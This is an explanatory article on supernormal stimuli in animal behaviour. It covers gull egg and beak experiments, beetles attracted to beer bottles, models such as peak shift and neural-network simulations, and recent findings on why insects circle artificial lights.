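The gulls' preferences do not match their own eggs. Brown resembles the most common background color of real herring gull eggs, but the gulls preferred green. Blue, which occurs naturally now and then, came fourth. Delius points out that herring gulls, unlike some other species, are under no obvious pressure to recognize their own eggs precisely, so he finds it surprising that such arbitrary preferences are so definite. He also notes that the group didn't relate the paints used on the models to the color scales used to describe real eggs, which makes it hard to say exactly how much the preferred green differs from natural egg colors. The preferences could also change somewhat. Gulls made to incubate an odd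 model later tended to retrieve that kind, unless it went against one of their strong initial preferences.

The herring gulls that retrieved large green eggs were not caught in an evolutionary trap. Gulls do not ordinarily find such eggs beside their nests, and biologists had put these there.

### Beaks

Adult herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip of the lower half, and chicks peck mainly at this patch. Friedrich Goethe showed in 1937 that chicks peck more when the patch is visible. He offered newborn chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its natural colors and one with the patch painted yellow to match the bill. Two chicks taken from a nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Those chicks might already have seen a parent's bill, but two chicks from an incubator, which had not, pecked 115 times at the red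 patch and 32 times at the plain bill. Goethe also noticed that chicks will peck at cherries and the red rubber soles of shoes.

Goethe had tested only four chicks and one color. Tinbergen extended the work with model heads whose patches were red, black or other colors. As ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) point out in *Tinbergen revisited*, his original data, published in Dutch in 1948, showed chicks pecking more at a model with a black patch. Textbooks have nonetheless repeated the result ever since as a demonstration that chicks prefer a red patch.

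Tinbergen later put this down to a mistake in his method. He had shown the chicks the red-patched model more often than the others, and he thought they had become less interested in it. He adjusted the data accordingly, which put red first. His later accounts described an experiment he had never carried out, in which he presented all the models equally often. Carel ten Cate traced the successive versions in a separate historical paper, whose abstract Machteld (2013) reproduces on a blog. Ten Cate relates the changes to their historical context and to "expectancy biases", the tendency of researchers to find what they expect.

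An invented example shows how the mistake could have mattered. Suppose a chick pecks 10 times when it first sees a red patch and 9 times when it first sees a black one, and pecks once less each time it sees the same model again. If the experimenter shows the red model four times, the chick gives it 10, 9, 8 and 7 pecks, an average of 8.5. If he shows the black model only once, it averages 9. Black has the higher average, even though the chick would peck more at red if it saw both models equally often. But a real preference for black would also give black the higher average, so an adjustment that assumes chicks lose interest needs independent support.

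Ten Cate and his colleagues ran two experiments with replicas of the original models. In the first, they showed the red model more often than the others, as Tinbergen had actually done, and red was again not the favorite. In the second, they showed all the models equally often, and red became the favorite while the order of the other models stayed the same. They also confirmed that showing the red model more often had reduced interest in it disproportionately. They conclude that Tinbergen's intuition and his corrected figures match their results reasonably well.

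So Tinbergen was right about the chicks, and apparently about why his first result had come out wrong. But he had presented an adjustment as though it were an observation, so anyone who relied on his later accounts was trusting his judgment about what the chicks would have done. The episode also matters for other peck counts, because the number of times a chick has seen a model can change which model appears best.

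Some retellings claim more than even the corrected data support. Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment*, a textbook page, says the red dot is necessary to release the pecking, but Goethe's chicks pecked 58 times at a bill without one, and Tinbergen's pecked readily at a black patch. The page also says that chicks pecked more at a pencil with a red eraser than at an accurate model of a gull's head without a red dot. That may be true, but, as in the comparison of the robin with the tuft of feathers, the model lacked its most effective feature. The result shows that red is important, but not that a pencil is a stronger stimulus than a real parent.

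The better evidence for a supernormal beak comes from a long study of what makes herring gull chicks peck, published by Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck in 1950. They varied the color, shape and position of the parts of a model head and counted the pecks. They used what they learned to make a thin red rod, about the size of a knitting needle, with three white bands near the end. It didn't look much like a gull, but chicks pecked at it more than at an accurate three-dimensional model of a parent's head, with white plumage and a red patch on a yellow bill.

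This head did have a red patch, which makes the comparison much fairer than the one with the pencil. But it was still a model, and the Groningen group's eggs show that a careful imitation can be less effective than the original. A living parent also moves and calls to its young. If the model head drew fewer pecks than a real one would have, the rod might have drawn more pecks than the model but no more than a living parent.

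Jack Hailman used the peck-counting method on laughing gulls, an American species with a dark head and a red bill. In June 1959 he and his wife tested chicks in a colony on Green Island, North Carolina, with flat cardboard heads they had painted with watercolors. Each chick saw one of three series of five heads before going back to its nest. Some chicks were newly hatched and still wet, while others were already growing their flight feathers. Parents had fed the older ones for weeks, so these chicks' pecking could reflect learning as well as how they responded at hatching.

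Hailman later found that newly hatched laughing gulls peck about as readily at a model of a herring gull's head as at a model of their own species' head, whereas older chicks prefer their own species. A newly hatched chick evidently doesn't need a close likeness of its parent. If its response depends on a few simple features, such as a narrow upright shape that moves and stands out in color, a rod could easily have more of them than a bill does.

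The most detailed study of the rod is a doctoral thesis on a third species, the lesser black-backed gull. Ross-Smith (2009) studied chicks on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel, for *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. She describes the supernormal response as chicks pecking at a higher rate at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at its end than at a parent's bill. To find out what makes the rod effective, she varied its diameter and the number and width of its stripes. She also tested its features one at a time and, in separate trials, removed them one at a time. Inexperienced chicks responded to a wide range of objects but quickly adjusted their responses with experience.

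Ross-Smith also tested an idea of Tinbergen and Perdeck's about why the rod works, and found little support for it. A newly hatched chick crouches in the nest and sees the parent's bill from below, so the bill might look thinner to the chick than it does from the side. The rod might therefore resemble what a chick normally sees more closely than a model head held in profile does. If so, the chick's response to the rod would be less puzzling, and might not even be supernormal.

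She found somewhat more support for another explanation, that the chicks were showing a food preference. When she offered them different foods, they chose items that shared features with the rod, including thinness, red color and white stripes. But she could not rule out a third possibility, that the response to the rod is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works and was never useful in itself. If the food explanation is right, the rod should be compared with natural foods as well as with the parent's bill, because a chick that pecks at it may be treating it as something to eat as well as something to beg from.

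Adult gulls do not share the chicks' liking for red when they retrieve eggs. Herring gull chicks offered patches of colored light at equal energy approached red and blue most and green least. Adults retrieving eggs have nearly the opposite preferences, with green first and blue and red last. Delius reports that the combination of features gulls prefer in an egg is largely specific to incubation. An object can therefore be supernormal for one response and repellent for another, even within the same species. For example, gulls peck at red eggs and throw them out.

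### Beer bottles

In September 1981, two biologists, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, were looking for insects near Dongara in Western Australia when they saw a large male beetle trying to mate with an empty beer bottle by the road. The bottle was a "stubbie", a squat brown one that held about 375 milliliters. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983), a two-page note, described what has since become one of the best-known examples of a misdirected instinct.

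Accounts of the first sightings differ slightly, but all involve only three or four beetles. *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), KUNC's copy of an NPR story that quotes from the note, describes one male on the first bottle and two more on other bottles nearby. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* describes two males landing on a bottle and then two more elsewhere. The biologists then laid four bottles on open ground where flying males could see them. Within 30 minutes two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and six males mounted the bottles in all. They stayed until the biologists moved them, and one held on while ants bit his extended genitals.

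The bottles were dry and the males gathered at the end away from the opening, so beer was not what attracted them. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males were attracted to the color of the glass and the small bumps, or tubercles, around the base. Female beetles of this species are large, shiny and golden brown, and their wing covers have rows of small pits that reflect light in a similar way to the bumps. Males fly a meter or two above the ground looking for the flightless females, so a big brown object that glints in the sun could well attract them.

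This is a reasonable guess, and Gwynne and Rentz presented it as one. Gwynne told Live Science that they had "surmised" it (*Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, 2011). To test it, they would have needed at least four kinds of bottle: brown with bumps, brown without bumps, clear with bumps and clear without bumps. If color and bumps both mattered, the brown bottles with bumps would attract the most males. The trial with four ordinary stubbies could only show that males come to stubbies, whereas the mayfly experiments on asphalt could separate the effects of brightness and polarization.

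Two later observations loosely fit the guess. A photograph taken near Yuna, Western Australia, in August 1981 shows a male of the same species on a piece of orange peel, which is also colorful, shiny and pitted. More recently, males have turned up on fluorescent orange and red objects, such as safety vests and vehicle indicator lights. In 2016 park rangers were planning a study of what drew them. A safety vest doesn't look much like a bottle, so the males may be responding to something fairly simple.

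The species has usually gone by the wrong name. Gwynne and Rentz called their beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, and most retellings still do. Entomologists had treated all the beetles in this small genus as one species since 1892. Then Bellamy and Weir (2008), in *The reinstatement of Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson 1879*, made the western beetles a separate species again. Their entry for the species, reproduced in Plazi's *Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson, 1879*, identifies the beetle in the bottle papers as *J. saundersii* and also records the male on the orange peel. They could not say exactly where its range ends. The Australian Faunal Directory's *Species Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson, 1878* accepts the name, though National Geographic still described the matter as debated in 2021.

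The bottle is a supernormal stimulus only if males respond more strongly to it than to a female. Gwynne and Rentz reported no test in which males chose between the two or met them in turn, and later writers have not pointed to one. Their observations are equally compatible with males that find a bottle just attractive enough to mount and would have left it for a female. Many writers, including National Geographic, still call the bottle a supernormal stimulus.

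A male beetle that stays on a bottle while ants bite him may be strongly motivated, or he may be stuck at one step in a chain of instinctive behavior. Each step in such a chain often needs its own stimulus, as Tinbergen found in a wasp that hunts honeybees. The wasp approaches anything of the right size that moves, hovers downwind of it, and pounces only if it smells of bee. It also pounces on sticks that smell of bee but doesn't sting them, probably because they feel wrong. If the beetle's mating works similarly, a male with a female would presumably finish and leave, but a bottle would never provide whatever ends the attempt. He would then stay longer on the bottle even if it attracted him less in the first place.

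Males may also mount almost anything that looks roughly like a female. Gwynne told Live Science that he knew of many animals in which males make mating mistakes but of none in which females do. He explained that sperm takes little energy to produce, so a male loses little by an occasional mistake. If so, selection would give males a low threshold for mounting, and a bottle could meet it without being more attractive than a female. But this explanation depends on each mistake being brief, and a male that clings to a bottle while ants attack him can be seriously harmed.

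The bottle may really be supernormal. Gwynne said that males have evolved to prefer the largest brown females they can find, because larger females have more eggs. If a male's response keeps growing with size beyond that of any real female, a stubbie would have an advantage, as the giant egg did with the oystercatchers. This is plausible, and one could test it by setting out bottles and captive females, equally far apart and equally easy to see from the air, and counting how many males approach each and which they try to mate with first. Counting males on roadside bottles wouldn't settle this, because there may be more bottles than females beside the road. The test is feasible with insects, since male silver-washed fritillaries, which are orange butterflies, have chosen plain orange paper models over receptive females.

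### How the bottle story grew

Two retellings make the missing comparison anyway, but neither gives experimental evidence for it. According to a Sunshine Coast Council page, males favor bottles over available females, though the page also describes the bottles as green. *The Giant Jewel Beetle That Mates With Beer Bottles*, an introductory article, describes males ignoring the females. Gwynne was more careful in 2011, saying that females were "probably" losing mates because of the bottles.

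The reported harm to the population has grown in the same way. The introductory article describes the habit as a serious threat to the species' survival. KUNC refers to a "discernible effect" on the beetle population, with males dying in the sun and leaving no offspring. Establishing such an effect would require counting the beetles, or at least comparing how many females went unmated in places with and without bottles. The 1983 note describes a dead male and others under attack by ants, and suggests only that litter might interfere with the beetles' mating. In the 2011 interview Rentz remembered more damage, with pieces of many beetles lying around the more attractive bottles. Even if his memory is accurate, we can't infer from the number of dead males how many females failed to mate, because a surviving male can mate with several.

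This affects whether the bottle counts as an evolutionary trap, as at least one conservation textbook calls it. A male killed by ants has clearly been harmed by his mistake. But a trap also requires that males prefer bottles to females, or at least don't prefer females, and evidence for that is missing for the same reason as before.

The story is often told with an unconfirmed happy ending. In KUNC's version, the beer companies heard about the beetles and replaced the bumps with smooth glass, and the males then lost all interest in bottles. If someone had recorded this happening, it would be good evidence that the bumps attracted the males. Gwynne wrote to the brewery, but he and Rentz never got an answer. Rentz told Live Science that the bottles he now found on the ground had no bumps around the base, and that perhaps the brewery had changed the design slightly. A television program claimed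 that the Swan Brewery had done so because of Gwynne and Rentz's research, but Gwynne said they had not been able to verify this.

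## Why an exaggerated cue can draw a stronger response

Oystercatchers' ancestors never had to choose between their own eggs and a giant one, so natural selection can't have favored birds that chose the giant egg. The preference is presumably a side effect of something that selection did favor. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such side effects. Some describe the mechanism behind a response and others its history, so more than one could be true of the same animal. They differ most in what they predict for cues far beyond their natural range.

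### Peak shift

One explanation comes from experiments on learning. A pigeon that has learned to peck at a light of one color for food will also peck at similar colors, usually less often. Psychologists call this spread of a response to new stimuli *generalization*, and they call a graph of the response against the stimulus a *generalization gradient*.

In a 1959 experiment, H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a 550-nanometer light but not at a light of another wavelength. The birds then pecked most at a wavelength on the far side of 550 nanometers from the unrewarded one. This displacement is called *peak shift*. In Hanson's data, reproduced in Ghirlanda and Enquist's *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, the peak moved further when the two training lights were closer in color. Animals show no such shift when they learn about a rewarded color or tone without having to tell it from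 a similar one.

The traditional explanation, which Kenneth Spence and Clark Hull developed in the 1930s and 1940s, uses two bell-shaped curves. Reward leaves a curve of excitation centered on the rewarded stimulus, and lack of reward leaves a curve of inhibition centered on the other. The response is the difference between them. Suppose an animal gets a reward for choosing objects of size 50 and nothing for choosing objects of size 40 (these numbers are invented). The excitatory curve has a height of 1, the inhibitory curve has a height of 0.5, and both have a standard deviation of 10. The response to an object of size x is then

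exp(−(x − 50)²/200) − 0.5 exp(−(x − 40)²/200).

At size 50 the response is 1 − 0.303, or about 0.70. At size 53 it is 0.956 − 0.215, or about 0.74, which is close to the maximum. Moving from 50 to 53 lowers excitation by 0.044 but lowers inhibition by 0.088, so the animal prefers a size for which it has never had a reward. The response falls back to about 0.70 by size 56 and to 0.54 at size 60.

The peak's shift depends heavily on the width of the curves. It is only about 0.6 when the standard deviation is 5, but nearly 8 when it is 30. Explaining a preference for a giant egg by peak shift therefore requires an independent measure of how widely the animal generalizes, because a wide enough curve could fit almost any preference.

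The width of the curves may also explain a result that doesn't match Hanson's. In *Generalization of color by chickens*, chicks that learned to tell a rewarded color from an unrewarded one showed a smaller peak shift after a fine discrimination than after a coarse one. The two-curve account can allow for this if learning a fine discrimination narrows the curves, but it doesn't predict by how much. Pigeons rewarded for responding to two wavelengths 10 nanometers apart also responded only slightly more to the colors in between, whereas simply adding two overlapping curves would predict a large increase.

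Peak shift is well established for learned discriminations, but extending it to evolved responses is an inference. Staddon (1975) addressed the evolutionary question in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, and Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) later reviewed the evidence from ethology and psychology in *A century of generalization*. They found similar patterns of generalization in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, whether the response was learned or inherited, and no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal responses. On this view, past selection has the same effect as training. Animals that responded to the right thing left more descendants than those that responded to something similar but wrong, so the inherited response is biased away from the wrong thing.

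In a training study, the experimenter chooses the unrewarded stimulus, but for an evolved response, researchers have to infer it. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that for a ringed plover it was the ground around the nest. The sand or gravel there is darker than the egg's background and lighter than its speckles. An egg that differed from the ground in the same way, but more strongly, would have darker speckles on a lighter background, like the black-and-white eggs that the plovers preferred. They think the color preferences of gulls could have a similar origin. This is plausible, but without evidence of what selection penalized, a theorist can pick whichever unrewarded stimulus would explain the observed preference.

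Training and selection also may not leave the same pattern. In *blocking*, an animal that first learns to respond to a light, and then to the light and a tone together, responds less to the tone alone than an animal trained only on the pair. Both animals respond equally to the pair. So two animals can respond alike to familiar stimuli but differently to a new one, depending on how they acquired the response. Ghirlanda and Enquist acknowledge that their model, which ignores how a response came about, only partly accounts for this.

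Zebra finches are a natural example of a learned preference for an exaggerated cue. Early in life, they learn to tell the sexes apart from their parents' appearance. Males later prefer a beak color slightly different from their mother's and further from their father's than hers is.

### Responses with no peak

Combining two bell curves always gives a response that peaks at some size, because both curves fall toward zero, but under a rule such as "the bigger, the better" the response keeps rising with size. The table compares the two-curve example with a rule that sets the response at 0.014 times the size, a factor chosen so that the two match at size 50.

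| Size | Response from two bell curves | Response from "the bigger, the better" |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 53 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 60 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 80 | 0.01 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.40 |

Suppose real eggs range in size from 45 to 53. A bird with either rule will choose the larger of any two real eggs, so both kinds of bird make the same choices and selection doesn't favor one over the other. Selection also didn't act against a preference for eggs of size 100, because there weren't any. This would not hold for a species that regularly found other large objects in its nest, such as the eggs of a bigger bird that leaves its young for others to raise.

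The lack of selection against preferring giant eggs explains how an open-ended rule could survive, but not why an animal would have one in the first place. Part of the reason may be how sense organs work. In an experiment by Huff, Sherman and Cohn, one group of rats got rewards for responding to noise at 78 decibels but not at 87, and another group had the reverse. In both groups, responding increased from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one and kept increasing beyond it. The first group responded more as the noise got quieter, so the effect was not simply a preference for loud noise.

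Bell curves can't produce this pattern. Ghirlanda (2002) argues in *Intensity generalisation* that the pattern is also hard to reconcile with the intuitive idea that animals respond to new things according to how similar they are to familiar ones. Under that idea, any change to a rewarded noise should weaken the response, because nothing is more similar to the noise than the noise itself.

In their 1999 model, Ghirlanda and Enquist replace similarity with *overlap*. They represent a stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor in a sense organ, on a scale from 0 to 1. To find the overlap of two stimuli, they multiply the two activations at each receptor and add up the results. The animal should respond more strongly to a new stimulus s the larger the value of

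d(s) = (overlap of s with the rewarded stimulus) − (overlap of s with the unrewarded stimulus).

A rewarded light might activate a single receptor to 0.6, and an unrewarded light might activate it to 0.4. A new light that activates the receptor to a then gives d = 0.6a − 0.4a = 0.2a, so d rises with a until the receptor reaches its maximum response. A light brighter than the rewarded one therefore has a higher d.

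Under the same rule, d keeps rising with intensity but peaks as color changes, because changing the wavelength shifts activity from some receptors to others. Suppose the rewarded color activates two receptors to 0.6 and 0.8, and the unrewarded color activates them to 0.8 and 0.6. Then d is 0.2 times the second receptor's activity minus 0.2 times the first's. As the color moves away from the unrewarded one, d rises at first. But the second receptor responds most strongly to one wavelength, and once the color is well past it, both receptors' activities fall toward zero and so does d.

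Ghirlanda and Enquist later reviewed many experiments and found this difference across them. When a change rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, responses peak close to the familiar stimulus, and the peak is not much stronger than the response to that stimulus. When a change adds stimulation, responses often keep rising and can become considerably stronger. Egg size is presumably more like intensity, since a bigger egg covers more of the retina, though a closer egg does too. If this is right, the oystercatcher's preference for a giant egg and the pigeon's preference for a shifted color may have a common explanation, even though the pigeon's preference has a peak and the oystercatcher's might not.

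The evidence for open-ended responses is mixed. Male grayling butterflies' preference for darker females showed no peak. Herring gulls reliably chose the lighter of two gray eggs, but they did not reliably prefer white to the darker shades. In a study whose abstract the Behaviorist Book Club reproduces, twelve pigeons learned to tell a rewarded brightness from an unrewarded one, and all of them responded most to a brightness beyond the rewarded one. Six were tested with only three values beyond it. Four of these peaked within that range, and the other two responded most to the most extreme value. A response that is still rising at the last value tested could peak further out.

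### Adding up features

A model can also draw a stronger response than the natural object by combining several exaggerated features. This is possible under Tinbergen's heterogeneous summation, in which separate features add to one response, if each feature varies in degree. Suppose a gull chick scores an object from 0 to 1 on redness, thinness, contrast and resemblance to a head, and pecks in proportion to the total (again, the numbers are invented). A parent's bill that scores 0.6 on each feature has a total of 2.4. A striped red rod that scores 0.9 on the first three features and 0 on the last has a total of 2.7, so the chick pecks at it more even though it looks nothing like a gull. A real bill can't become as thin as the rod because it also has to catch and hold food.

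An exaggerated cue would not draw a stronger response if its features were simply present or absent. *Attention & Categorization*, a university course page, gives the example of a pigeon trained to peck at the letter R. The pigeon might also peck somewhat at P, which has the same vertical line and half-oval, and less at V. But if the response depended only on how many of R's features a letter had, no letter could draw a stronger response than R, which has them all.

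Summation predicts that improving one feature adds about the same amount to the response whatever the other features are like, which is roughly what the Groningen group found with herring gull eggs. It doesn't determine whether the response to each feature peaks or keeps rising as the feature is exaggerated, so it can combine with either of the earlier accounts.

### When the preference was right

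Some of these preferences may have been beneficial. If larger eggs produced stronger chicks, a bird that rescued its largest egg first would have gained by it. The same explanation may apply to the mate preferences of many animals. *Mate choice and the supernormality effect in female sticklebacks (Gasterosteus aculeatus)* points out that a female stickleback's eggs in one season can weigh two to three times as much as she does, so she has good reason to be careful about who fathers them. Amotz Zahavi proposed in the 1970s that only a strong male can bear an ornament that handicaps him, which would make a long tail or a bright color a reliable guide to his quality.

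This adaptive account explains why a preference arose, whereas peak shift, overlap and summation describe how it works. For example, many plant-feeding insects prefer yellow to the green of ordinary leaves. *Do carnivorous plants exploit prey perceptual bias?* (Tagawa, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) explains that such insects find leaves mainly with receptors for green light, which work in opposition to those for blue. Yellow strongly activates the green receptors and suppresses the blue ones, so it produces a stronger version of the signal that a leaf does. The insects may also have benefited from this preference, because young and aging leaves, which have less chlorophyll, tend to have more soluble nitrogen in their sap. Tagawa and colleagues note that not everyone accepts that the preference had this benefit.

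Researchers put out sticky cards in four colors in a wetland in Taiwan and compared the insects caught. The ratio of green to blue receptor activity, modeled on an aphid's eye, was 1.47 for green cards, 2.19 for yellow-green and 3.24 for yellow. The yellow cards caught the most aphids, whiteflies and related insects. They caught more than the white cards, which were the brightest, so brightness alone does not explain the catch. The yellow cards' ratio was not far above the average of 2.90 for the leaves of a local sundew, a plant that traps insects. The experiment therefore supports the idea that these insects prefer yellow, but does not show whether the preference peaks at some more extreme ratio.

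Other researchers are less inclined to look for a benefit. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, argue that theories of adaptive behavior apply only once evolution has reached an equilibrium, and that the behavior of interacting animals often has not reached one. An animal could then have a preference that never benefited it, only because the way it recognizes things is biased.

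### Networks that choose a mate

In *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses* (1993), Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak tried to show that such leanings arise by themselves. They ran computer simulations with artificial neural networks, programs in which simple units pass signals to one another through connections of adjustable strength. They claim that any mechanism for recognizing signals has inevitable biases, which may be enough to explain the evolution of extravagant male ornaments.

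Enquist and Arak used a procedure that imitates natural selection to train neural networks, each representing a female bird, to accept a crude picture of a bird with a long tail and reject one with a short tail. Each network had a retina of six by six cells, ten units in a middle layer and one output unit, whose activity meant that the female accepted the male. They then showed the networks new pictures, and some birds with even longer tails drew a stronger response than the one the networks had learned to accept. The Down To Earth magazine article *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* reported that this overcame a limitation of Darwin's theory, which had never explained why females have such tastes.

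Masashi Kamo, Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa repeated the simulation and got a different result, which Kamo (2000) describes in detail in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*. They used the same layout and pictures, with a tail two squares long for the right species and one square long for the wrong one. In each generation, they tested 20 networks on 150 pictures: 50 of the right species, 50 of the wrong one and 50 random patterns. A network gained a point for accepting a male of the right species and lost one for accepting anything else. The next generation consisted of two copies of each of the ten best networks, with small random changes to some connections.

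After 10,000 generations, the networks accepted the right species 98.1% of the time and the wrong one 2.6% of the time. They often accepted a bird with a tail three squares long, but less often than the bird from their training. Kamo and his coauthors also used partly gray squares to make tails of fractional length, in case the peak response had moved by less than a square, but it was still at a length of two.

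An acceptance rate of 98.1% leaves little room for a stronger response, so this was not an ideal test for a supernormal stimulus. But if the networks had preferred longer tails, they should have accepted them at least as often, and they didn't. Kamo concludes that the original result was an artifact of poor training. Enquist and Arak may have stopped too early, used weaker selection or chosen their random patterns badly, but they did not describe their procedure fully enough for anyone to tell. When Kamo's group replaced the random patterns in every generation instead of keeping the same 20, the networks learned much less well, still accepting the wrong species about 20% of the time.

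The rerun shows that a bias toward exaggeration is not inevitable, but animals may still have one. Few animals get thousands of rounds of practice on the same examples, so they may be more like the poorly trained networks. Kamo's later simulations are consistent with this. In one version, networks inherited their recognition system from a parent, and in the other, each new network started afresh and learned for a limited time. Signals became more exaggerated when each network had to learn for itself. This also complicates the inference from learned peak shift to evolved preferences, because inherited and learned recognition led to different amounts of exaggeration.

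*An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* (Dawkins and Guilford, 1995) criticizes using such simple models to explain ornaments at all. A grid of 36 cells omits most of what an eye and brain do, so it can show that a bias is possible but not that a particular bird has it. Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap model, which works directly on receptor activity, has a similar limitation. It fails for lines tilted at different angles, which all cover the same small region near their centers, unless the modeler adds another stage of processing.

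### Telling the accounts apart

The most direct test is to increase a cue in many steps until it is far beyond anything in nature. A response that peaked just past the natural value would favor peak shift, and one that kept rising would favor an open-ended rule. The experimenter would have to measure fear separately, since fear may hold gulls back from the largest eggs.

Another test would change what the animal has to avoid by comparing two populations of the same bird, one living beside a similar species with shorter tails and the other beside one with longer tails. If peak shift explains the females' preferences, they should prefer unusually long tails in the first population and unusually short ones in the second. If they have a fixed preference for longer tails, both populations should show it. Raising chicks apart from other birds could help separate inherited preferences from learned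 ones.

Experiments with plovers could test the nest-background explanation. Ghirlanda and Enquist predict that a plover will prefer a normal egg to a plain one the color of the ground, and the plain egg to a dark one with light speckles. Researchers could test summation by repeating the Groningen group's experiment on other species. Testing the adaptive account requires different evidence, such as whether larger eggs within the natural range produce more surviving young.

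Computer modeling and 3D printing now make some of these tests easier. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) asked how closely a harmless fly must resemble a wasp to avoid being eaten. They scanned real insects, blended their shapes, colors, patterns and sizes by computer, and printed the results. Wild great tits near Cambridge learned that dishes with a printed fly on the lid held a mealworm and that dishes with a printed wasp did not.

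In one experiment, the researchers drew a line between two species of wasp and extended it past both to make models more extreme than either. The birds tended to open a model's dish sooner the further it was from the nearest real wasp, so they did not avoid the exaggerated wasps most. This is weak evidence against peak shift, because the line joined two wasps, and going further along it did not make a model less like the rewarded fly. The birds also had many days to learn that the exaggerated wasps had mealworms under them. A better test would extend the line from the fly through the wasp and record the birds' first choices, before they could learn what the new dishes held.

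## Insects at artificial lights: losing track of which way is up

Films of insects near lamps, published in 2024, suggest that the light upsets their sense of which way is up and that most of them are not trying to reach the lamp, even though "like a moth to a flame" is a stock phrase for a fatal desire. They circle because a tilted insect turns as it flies. In contrast, mayflies that lay eggs on asphalt, male jewel beetles that climb onto bottles, and oystercatchers that choose giant eggs all go to the object that misleads them, so it seems natural to say that they want it.

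Either way, insects that circle a street lamp are easy prey for bats and other predators, and some eventually fall to the ground exhausted and die (University of Würzburg, *Light Pollution Disturbs Moths Even in the Dark*, 2024).

### Older explanations

Before these films, biologists mostly discussed four explanations. One was that insects fly to lamps as if to escape. An insect in a dark thicket can get out by flying toward the brightest gap in the leaves, and The New York Times' *Why Are Insects Drawn to Light* (2023) describes the idea that a lamp at night looks like one of these gaps. If this is right, the insect is trying to reach the brightest place in view, which is close to wanting the lamp.

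The most popular explanation, according to Scientific American's *Why Insects Are Attracted to Light at Night*, was that insects confuse lamps with the moon. The moon is so far away that its direction hardly changes as an insect flies, so an insect can hold a straight course by keeping the moon at a constant angle. A lamp is close, and its direction changes as the insect passes. To keep a lamp at a constant angle, the insect has to keep turning. Let α be the angle between the insect's heading and the direction of the lamp, and let v be the insect's speed. Its distance from the lamp, D, then changes at the rate

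dD/dt = −v cos α.

An insect that keeps a light at 80° to its heading spirals inward, cutting its distance from the light by about two-thirds on each circuit. At 90° it circles at a constant distance, and at 100° it spirals outward, roughly tripling its distance on each circuit. Insects traveling in random directions would hold an angle above 90° as often as one below it, so if they were mistakenly using the light as a compass, about as many would spiral away from it as toward it.

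Some moths steer by the sky. *Bogong moths use a stellar compass for long-distance navigation at night* describes tests of migrating moths under clear starry skies at two times of night, so that the stars and a half-full moon had moved between tests. Such a compass could explain how these species behave at lamps, but having one doesn't mean they use it there.

The other two explanations were heat and blinding. Candles and campfires are warm, but Cosmos' *Why do insects fly towards artificial lights?* points out that insects also gather at cold LEDs. A bright light might dazzle eyes adapted to the dark and leave an insect unable to find its way out. The review *The impact of artificial light at night on nocturnal insects* mentions a less familiar idea, that an insect looking for darkness might head for a Mach band, an illusory dark strip that an eye can see beside a bright edge such as a lamp's.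 The review also notes that some insects spiral at lamps, some fly straight in, and some perch and appear stunned, and that how well each explanation works varies with the species.

Most of these explanations are about where the insect is heading. Researchers needed three-dimensional flight paths to choose between the explanations, but had little such data because insects are small, fast and hard to see at night.

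### What the cameras recorded

Samuel Fabian of Imperial College London, Yash Sondhi, then at Florida International University, and their colleagues collected this data for *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (2024). At two field sites in Costa Rica, they made 477 videos covering 10 insect orders (large groups such as beetles and flies), using hanging and standing lights and high-speed infrared cameras (Science News Explores, *Which way is up?*). In a London laboratory, they used motion capture to record the insects' position and posture, mainly in four species of moths and dragonflies.

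The insects generally flew at right angles to the lamp with their backs tilted toward it, rather than steering toward it. On the team's index of this tilt, insects near a light scored between 0.79 and 0.84, while darters, a kind of dragonfly, scored 0.17 in darkness. The tilt therefore depended on the light and wasn't simply how insects fly in a laboratory.

Darters are also useful because they are active by day, so it would be odd to explain their behavior at a lamp by a habit of navigating by the moon.

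Biologists already called this tilt the *dorsal light response*, a flying insect's reflex of turning its back toward the brightest region it sees. Even at night, the sky is normally brighter than the ground, so this reflex keeps the insect upright. Its sense of gravity helps less in flight than one might expect. A turning insect has the same difficulty as passengers in a smoothly banking airplane, who still feel pressed toward the cabin floor although it no longer faces the ground. Physics Today's *Why insects orbit light at night* adds that dragonflies, butterflies and other large insects have some passive stability, while smaller ones fly more turbulently and rely more on vision. But passive stability did not protect the dragonflies in the laboratory, which also tilted toward the lamp.

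Earlier experiments with hoverflies support the idea that insects use light to tell which way is up. *Flight in the dark* describes how researchers dropped hoverflies upside down in arenas with different lighting. With light and visible features around them, the flies turned over and flew. They crashed significantly more often in darkness, with light from below, or in a lit arena without visual features. The researchers concluded that over about 300 milliseconds, hoverflies tell which way is down mostly by sight and assume light comes from above. Their crashes in the featureless arena suggest that they also need to see something besides the light.

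Fabian and his colleagues saw three main patterns of disrupted flight, which Scientific American's *Why Insects Are Lured to Lights in the Night* also describes. Each depends on where the light is:

- An insect with the lamp to its side rolls its back toward the lamp, and the roll turns it around the lamp. This is *orbiting*.
- An insect that has passed beneath the lamp has the light above and behind it. It pitches its nose up to keep its back to the light and climbs more and more steeply until it runs out of speed. This is *stalling*.
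- An insect above the lamp has the light below it and flips upside down. Its wings then push it toward the ground, and it often crashes. This is *inverting*.

An insect trying to reach a lamp would have no obvious reason to flip over above it, since it would only have to descend. Orbiting, by contrast, could be a failed approach, perhaps because the insect was flying too fast to hit such a small target.

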